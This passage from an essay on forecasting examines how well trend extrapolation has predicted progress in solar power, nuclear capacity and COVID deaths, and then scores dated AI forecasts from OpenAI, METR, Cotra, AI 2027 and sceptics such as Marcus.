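They also found that forecast errors shrank as they used more years of past data, from 4 up to 16, as one would expect if slopes seldom change much. This is some reason to prefer METR's slope since 2019 to its slope since 2024. However, an average over 53 technologies can't outweigh good evidence that the trend has changed in a particular technology, and since early 2025 AI time horizons have grown much faster than the long-run trend.

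The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the line predicted.

### Solar power and birth rates

Solar power is the best-known case of experts expecting a trend to level off too early. Astral Codex Ten reproduces Auke Hoekstra's chart of successive forecasts from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency expected additions of solar power to level off or fall, but the additions kept growing.

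Forecasts of solar costs were just as bad. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections that nine teams of climate-policy modellers had made for 2010 to 2020. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and no projection was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. The table shows how far costs would fall over a decade at each of these rates.

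| Yearly fall in cost | Cost left after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% |
| 6% (faster than every projection) | 54% |
| 10% (long-run trend for solar modules) | 35% |
| 15% (actual) | 20% |

The comparison is rough because the long-run trend covers only modules, while the other figures cover whole systems. Even so, a straight-line extrapolation would also have underestimated progress, though by much less than the modellers did.

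The modellers often assumed a floor on costs and limits on how quickly countries could install solar power, because their models otherwise projected implausibly fast solar construction. But Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the floors, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them. An assumed floor limits the progress a cost forecast can show, just as an assumed ceiling does in a capability forecast. Either can easily make a forecast less accurate if nobody has evidence for its level.

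The same bias has appeared in other energy technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert and trend-based forecasts for six of them, in which all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

Straight-line extrapolation has worked less well for solar output than for solar cost. Solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year over three decades, according to Way and colleagues. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that simply extrapolating solar's growth would have it supplying 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Between 2015 and 2024, solar generation grew about eightfold, or just over 25% a year, whereas 44% a year would have meant nearly 27-fold growth. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so the extrapolated figure for 2027 will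 be far too high.

Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Solar's growth rate did slow, as some people expected, but official forecasters were badly wrong to expect yearly additions to stop growing.

Astral Codex Ten's other example is birth rates. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would flatten out, but in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. As late as 2008, the forecasters relied on a theory that all countries would eventually converge towards 1.85 children per woman.

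A decline in birth rates has to flatten eventually. South Korea's fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, and at that pace it would have reached zero around 2034, but it rose slightly in 2024.

### When the line was wrong

Nuclear power is the standard example used to warn against technological optimism. Its costs in the United States doubled or tripled over the decades, and Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for much of that time. But those forecasts came from experts rather than from trend extrapolation, and a line fitted to nuclear power's own rising costs would probably have done better.

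Nuclear capacity is a fairer test of extrapolation. The world had about 17 gigawatts in 1970 and about 135 in 1980. Two more decades at that growth rate would have brought it to more than 8,000 gigawatts by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350.

In the spring of 2020, both exponential and S-shaped curves could give poor forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Total deaths reached about 4,000 at the end of March and were doubling roughly every three days. Extending that trend as a straight line on a logarithmic plot would have given four million deaths by the end of April, when the actual total was about 63,000. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation instead fitted an S-shaped curve. In April it projected about 60,000 deaths by early August, but by then more than 150,000 people had died.

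The exponential was wrong by a factor of more than 60 within a month, and the S-curve was wrong by a factor of about 2.5 within four months. When a quantity doubles every three days, any delay in noticing a bend in the trend leads to a large error. AI trends double over months, so a forecaster has much more time to correct the line before the error grows that large.

Sometimes an analyst can see a trend's limit in advance by splitting the trend into parts. The cost of building coal power plants fell for much of the twentieth century, but fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, and its cost has shown no long-term decline. Even if the plants had cost nothing to build, the total cost would have fallen by no more than 60%.

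### Experts against simple rules

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of experts' predictions of political and economic events over almost 20 years. Participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

The experts made some 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a much wider margin.

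This is a good reason to distrust an expert who feels that a trend is about to break, but it is weaker support for a long exponential forecast. On questions like these, "more of the same" usually means that growth stays in its usual range or that a government keeps power, which is a much safer prediction than a thousandfold increase.

### Why damped trends are a problem for the straight line

In a forecasting competition, researchers use many methods to forecast the same large set of time series, then score the forecasts against later values. A 1982 competition used 1,001 series, mostly sales and economic figures. Methods that extended a linear trend typically overshot when forecasting far ahead.

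Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, reused the 1,001 series to test a trend whose slope shrinks with distance:

forecast n periods ahead = S + (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ) · T

S is the current level and T the current trend per period. If the damping parameter φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is 0.9, each period adds 10% less than the one before. The method sets φ for each series from its past data. The table shows the average percentage errors.

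| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |

The last two rows cover only monthly series, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. The median errors of the two methods were nearly the same up to six periods ahead, so over that range damping helped mainly by preventing large errors.

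Damped trends have continued to perform well. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) knows of only one comparative study in which another method, Theta, was more accurate. Other researchers showed that Theta is equivalent to a standard method with half the slope of a fitted straight line, so it also reduces the trend. When Gardner and McKenzie later fitted damped trends to the 3,003 series of a newer forecasting competition, the method damped the trend to some degree in 84% of them.

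One reason damping works is that a slope is only an estimate. A very steep estimate is often steep partly by luck, so the true slope is likely to be lower. Slopes also change, and they have more time to change over a longer forecast.

This counts against extending a straight line by default. A damped trend has been more accurate on typical series, and it can also be used without a detailed theory of the trend. Defenders of the straight line often cite the lack of such a theory as their reason for extending the line.

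METR's series isn't typical, though. Gardner and McKenzie looked separately at a sample that included 20 yearly series, most of which had strong trends. The method damped only about 20% of those and was about as accurate as the straight line. A rival program damped every series, and it predicted far too little growth when the trend was strong. The competition also tested linear trends in the original units, whereas AI forecasters extend trends in logarithms.

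A forecaster could damp an AI trend by assuming fewer doublings each year than the year before. The next table shows this for a time horizon that currently doubles three times a year.

| Years ahead | Straight line | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 doublings | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| No limit | Unlimited | 27 | 12 |

With a φ of 0.9, the damped forecast after two years is lower than the undamped one by less than a factor of two, a difference METR could hardly detect. After five years, it is lower by a factor of 15.

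Gardner interprets φ in terms of how often a trend restarts with a new slope. The average time between restarts is φ/(1 − φ) periods, which is nine years for a yearly φ of 0.9 and four years for 0.8. METR's series seems to have had one restart in seven years, so a value in this range would be reasonable. But that restart was an acceleration, and the φ fitted to a series that has just sped up would probably be close to 1.

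Gardner and McKenzie did not allow φ above 1, because they thought an accelerating trend was "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. Gardner also quotes a 1989 book by Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies and markets and found that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors. That is a reason not to choose a superexponential curve for AI progress just because it fits, though it doesn't refute superexponential models, which are supported by other arguments.

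### Whether the samples are fair

The hindcasts probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production data with no gaps, so a product that failed after six years couldn't be included. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen.

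That second step used the whole record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Suppose a technology's cost fell by 10% a year for seven years and then stayed flat for another 13, with yearly shocks of about 15%. A straight line extrapolated from the first seven years would have been badly wrong. But over the full 20 years, the decline would probably fail the significance test, which would exclude the bad forecast from the results.

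Way and colleagues write that costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Carbon capture, for example, hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. AI already belongs to the minority that has improved quickly, so this record doesn't imply that its progress will probably stop. A more relevant measure is the share of technologies that kept improving after their first seven years of improvement. A sample chosen for improvement over the full period will overstate that share.

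The sample is also mostly chemicals. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies that way, including metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series end just before the 1973 oil shock, which made many chemicals much more expensive to produce.

The famous stories about failed forecasts were chosen because someone was embarrassingly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's list contains only forecasts that expected a trend to bend sooner than it did, and a critic of extrapolation could make a similar list of forecasts that extended a trend too far, such as those for nuclear capacity. Neither list would show how often each mistake happens. The hindcasts are better evidence despite their flaws, because the researchers scored every forecast they could make from the data series they kept.

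### How AI differs from the technologies in the hindcasts

AI is improving faster than any technology in these samples. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year, and the costs of four kinds of computer and laser hardware fell by 30% or more. None of the other 48 technologies' costs fell by much more than 11%. METR's long-run trend of 3.6-fold growth a year is equivalent to a yearly fall of 72%. The error formula might still hold at that rate, but nobody has tested whether it does.

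The hindcasts also test forecasts of cost, while METR's chart tracks ability. Farmer and Lafond chose cost because cost data were available and comparable across technologies. A cost can keep halving for a long time without reaching zero, whereas some abilities run into physical limits, as clock speed and airspeed did. The results therefore apply more directly to the falling price of a fixed level of AI performance than to the length of tasks AI can do.

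Prices also understate how much televisions have improved, because a modern television is far better than an early one. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which helps it avoid this problem, but only if its old and new tasks are comparable.

The most serious gap in the evidence is about what happens when growth in inputs slows. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. Wright's law and the straight line both predict that costs will fall by about 7% a year. If production then slows and a doubling takes six years, Wright's law predicts a fall of less than 4% a year, while the straight line still predicts 7%. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell which formula was right. Their data support extending a line while production keeps growing exponentially, but can't show what would happen to AI progress if spending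 on compute stopped growing at its present rate.

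## How AI trend lines and their sceptics have scored

Few dated predictions about AI have come due, but there are enough for a rough scorecard. A fair scorecard must record the same details for trend lines and sceptics, namely the prediction, the method behind it, the outcome, and whether progress was faster or slower than predicted.

### OpenAI's 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, but cautioned that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, so it made no forecast for 2025. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, was more confident, telling a congressional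 committee that "we expect this to continue for the next 5 years", according to Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018).

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put OpenAI's line at just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021. A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. By mid-2025, 42 months later, the line reaches

10^6 × 8.64 × 10^19 × 2^(42/3.4) ≈ 4.5 × 10^29 operations

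Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute for a model released by that summer is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The line was too high by a factor of about 900. At the cloud prices that Lohn and Musser used, a training run as large as the line predicted would have cost more than $2 trillion. Brockman's five-year period ended in mid-2023, when the largest model was probably GPT-4 and the line was already about 160 times too high.

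Carey had called Brockman's forecast bold. He put the cost of the largest experiment at $10 million and calculated that it would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a government willing to spend $200 billion could sustain it for five or six years. Even if new hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last only about ten years. Carey presented these figures as upper limits and said growth might slow sooner, which it did.

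A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), argued that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it. The post counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the previous three years. In January 2022, however, Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3 (2020).

They disagreed mainly because they measured from different starting points. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, only twice as much as the previous record, set by DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017, so growth since that record had almost stopped. But AlphaGo Zero was about 50 times above the fitted line. GPT-3 was 5.5 times below the line, which put it about eight months behind the trend.

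Individual estimates were also uncertain. Commenters on the forum post discussed two estimates for DeepMind's AlphaStar that differed by a factor of 40, and the higher one would have put the trend roughly on track in 2019.

Lohn and Musser made the most precise of the sceptical forecasts. They were right that the trend would break, which they expected to happen within two to three years at the latest, and "certainly well before 2026". Had the trend continued, a single training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and as much as US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, the second date would move by only five months.

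They were less accurate in expecting better algorithms and specific applications to matter more than scaling up compute. Algorithms did improve quickly, but the compute used in the largest training run also grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from the same Georgetown research centre, correctly noted that compute was growing more slowly than in the 2010s, but wrongly suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. A commenter on the 2021 post did better by passing on a suggestion that the slowdown might be a temporary result of disruptions to supply and demand.

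OpenAI's mistake was more in the slope than in the shape of the curve. *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Starting from the level of OpenAI's line in May 2018 and doubling every 5.7 months gives about 4 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4. A straight line with this gentler slope would have been a very accurate forecast, but nobody could have fitted it in 2018 because it uses four more years of data.

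Even a correct forecast of compute would not have settled what to expect from AI. Brockman used the trend to argue that general AI might be near. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could easily be a reason to expect very capable systems later.

### METR's line and Cotra's forecast

METR's March 2025 trend, by contrast, underestimated progress. From a horizon of one hour in February 2025, a 207-day doubling time gives about 3.2 hours in February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower bound of the 95% interval was well above the trend's prediction.

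According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Those doubling times give 5 to 14 hours for February 2026, a range that includes the measured value. But only six data points supported the faster trend, so METR had good reason to prefer the slower one.

Writing for METR nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors reported that horizons had grown about sixfold. The paper's 207-day doubling time would have given 2.5-fold growth. The author still thought the paper had done well on the long-run slope and on the 2030 date for month-long tasks. The slope does fit 2019 to early 2025 well, but for the following year it predicted only about half as many doublings as occurred, and the 2030 date now looks too late.

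*METR Time Horizons* itself predicted that the faster growth, about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November 2026 figures show no slowdown yet, with growth still tenfold.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct a trend line by judgement. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have accelerated, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

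Weeks later METR tested Opus 4.6 and estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative". She didn't take the estimate literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

By the autumn, the best models reportedly had time horizons of about 30 to 40 hours. That is above Cotra's first median and close to the top of her original range, but well below her revised guess. To get from 40 hours in early September to 100 hours by the end of December, the time horizon would have to double about every 89 days. Cotra was right that her first forecast was too low, but she may have overcorrected.

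Cotra also passed on a colleague's conjecture that human working time would soon start to exaggerate the difficulty of long tasks, because teams can split a month of work among several people. If so, horizons measured in solo working time should have started to grow superexponentially around then. METR's data show no such acceleration, since the November slope is slightly slower than the 89-day one from January.

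### *AI 2027* and its changing grades

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, rested on a forecast that bent upwards. Early the next year, the group graded its own numbers in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the actual pace of each quantity with its pace in the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The table gives some of the results.

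| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon, against the model's central path | 100% | 104% |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 100% | 66% |

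The last two rows differ because the published graph contained an error. The 104% figure is the better test of the model, but readers saw the forecast that scored 66%.

The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. The project averaged over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have raised the grade to 75%, and taking their median would have raised it to 84%. The authors rejected both methods because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress.

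Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* introduces a survey of forecasts for the year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. However, they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade for *AI 2027* to roughly 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's own figure was about 75%. By then they had stopped counting some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Those scores included SWE-bench, one of the scenario's worst misses, so part of the rise probably came from grading a different set of predictions.

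The accelerating curve for time horizons has been much less accurate in 2026 than it was in 2025. Its central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. The best benchmark-based estimate in November was about nine hours, which is 3.7 doublings short. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take about 15 months.

The scenario looks better on its central claim, that AI would speed up AI research. In August its authors still rated progress on this measure, relative to the scenario, as much slower than on most of the others, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. METR then studied Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which they called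 "very unexpected". METR's finding is too uncertain to count as a success for the scenario yet, but it surprised others too. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was about two times.

Kokotajlo's own dates have moved back and forth. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. In August he tried another straight line on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would require a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes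 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. Within three months, METR's report had led him and his colleagues to expect that AI able to replace even the human researchers would arrive in 2027.

### Forecasters who expected less

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by mid-2022 and just over 50% by mid-2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how fast they expected progress to be. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

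The same forecasters were closer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They predicted 57% for mid-2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, predicting 70% when the result was 67%. People mention that miss much less often than the one on MATH.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. The experts gave an 8.6% probability that it would happen by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard that year.

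Paul Christiano, who trusts smooth trends, had given a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8%, about the same as the experts, so this should not count as a win for people who trust such trends.

In 2026 the institute asked another panel of experts when general AI would arrive, and their median date was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

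Other forecasts of this kind have moved a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected general AI sooner than nearly everyone else did, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds that the whole range of forecasts has been moving towards his. These changes in opinion don't show which forecasts are right, and if general AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, the older surveys will have been closer.

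### Claims that AI had hit a wall

Gary Marcus published the best-known of these claims in March 2022, in an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger models would remain unreliable and that scaling laws might stop holding. He did not give a date or name a score that future models would fail to reach. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much more capable than its predecessors, although it still made things up, as Marcus had expected.

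In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He didn't expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4, but said he might be wrong. By Lee's figures from METR's chart, the horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to three hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. Gates was clearly wrong on this measure.

Marcus made more specific predictions in March 2024. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level that year, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to AI models making things up. He deserves credit for all three predictions, since several companies caught up with GPT-4, GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025, and models kept making things up. But by December 2024, o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's, because OpenAI had trained it to reason.

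Reports in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than expected led to another round of such claims. Marcus wrote on his blog that language models "have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, made the narrower claim to Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

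Sutskever was right for at least the next few months, since GPT-4.5 did worse at mathematics than smaller reasoning models. But he hadn't said that AI progress would stop, and readers who took his remark as a forecast of a general slowdown were wrong, because progress continued.

Sceptics have done best when they named a particular input or method and gave a reason why it would run out. Carey, like Lohn and Musser, knew what compute cost, and Sutskever understood pretraining. Sceptics who predicted a limit to what AI could do, without saying what would cause it, have mostly been wrong so far.

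### Do the lines beat the sceptics?

Forecast errors measured in compute, benchmark scores and medals aren't directly comparable, so the next table uses time. It compares how long each forecast allowed for something to happen with how long it took.

| Forecast | Method | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend: a training run the size of Grok 4's | Straight line | 52 months | 86 months |
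| METR's 2025 trend: 12-hour horizon | Straight line | 24 months | 11 months |
| Cotra: 24-hour horizon | Line raised by judgement | 11 months | Probably under 8 months |
| *AI 2027*: average of its 2025 numbers | Accelerating scenario | 6 months | 9 months |
| MATH: score of 50% | Judgement | 46 months | 10 months |
| Olympiad gold, experts | Judgement | About 8 years | Under 3 years |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | Judgement | About 13 years | Under 3 years |

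The two straight-line forecasts missed by factors of 1.7 and 2.1, in opposite directions. The three forecasts based on judgement missed by factors of about three to five, and all predicted slower progress than occurred. On this small sample, a straight line is a better starting point than the intuition of experts or superforecasters.

The comparison makes the trend lines look better than it should, because they and the human forecasts were scored on different questions. MATH was new in 2021 and had almost no past scores to extrapolate, and the Olympiad question had no usable series of medal results. People underestimated AI on both, but that doesn't show that a trend line would have been more accurate.

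In one direct comparison, the S-curve by Ge and colleagues came slightly closer to the measured value than METR's 2025 straight line did. After adjustment for METR's newer task suite, the S-curve gives a time horizon of about 3.9 hours for February 2026, while the measured value was 12 hours. But the S-curve had the advantage of nine more months of data, and its ceiling was wrong.

A log-linear forecast has failed if the growth rate doubles, even though forecasts of a slowdown were further off. METR's trend line correctly predicted that time horizons would keep growing exponentially, and people were right to use it to reject claims that progress would stall. But anyone who used it to plan for 2026 would have expected models with about a quarter of the time horizon that METR measured.

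Defenders can answer that it is good practice to update the line as new models come out, but the updated line must then be scored too. Starting from Opus 4.6, METR's 89-day trend was too high for September 2026, and the old 207-day trend was too low by slightly more.

Naam, though a critic, grants that METR, the AI Futures Project and others have been "stunningly accurate" in many cases. His main objection is that companies' own data on real research tasks now show something different. If he is right, forecasters have been judging their predictions by tests that exaggerate what AI can do, and the sceptics' record is better than it looks.

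### Selective memory and too few cases

The MATH and Olympiad predictions and Marcus's title are famous because they were so far off. Few people repeat a sceptical forecast that turned out right, such as Lohn and Musser's, or an optimistic one that missed by a third.

The best protection is a complete list of predictions made in advance. The State of AI Report (2026) comes close. Each annual edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades all of them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The success rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones.

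The report's writers choose and grade their own predictions, and the totals don't show whether the misses were too optimistic or too pessimistic. But the writers can't leave out embarrassing misses. A similar record for trend lines would list every AI series that someone had extrapolated by a given date, including those nobody now cites.

Progress was faster than forecast in five of the seven rows in the table above. A fair coin lands heads at least five times in seven tosses 23% of the time, so this would be weak evidence of a general bias even if the rows were independent, which they aren't. The experts and superforecasters answered the same question. METR's trend and Cotra's forecast use the same task suite and depend on the same few models, and the other two fast results are in mathematics.

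If forecasts that share a cause are counted together, there may be only three or four separate cases: the growth of compute after 2018, the unexpected progress in mathematics in 2022, and the spread of reasoning models from late 2024, which probably affected most of the later forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods. With so few cases, one more surprise in either direction could change the ranking.
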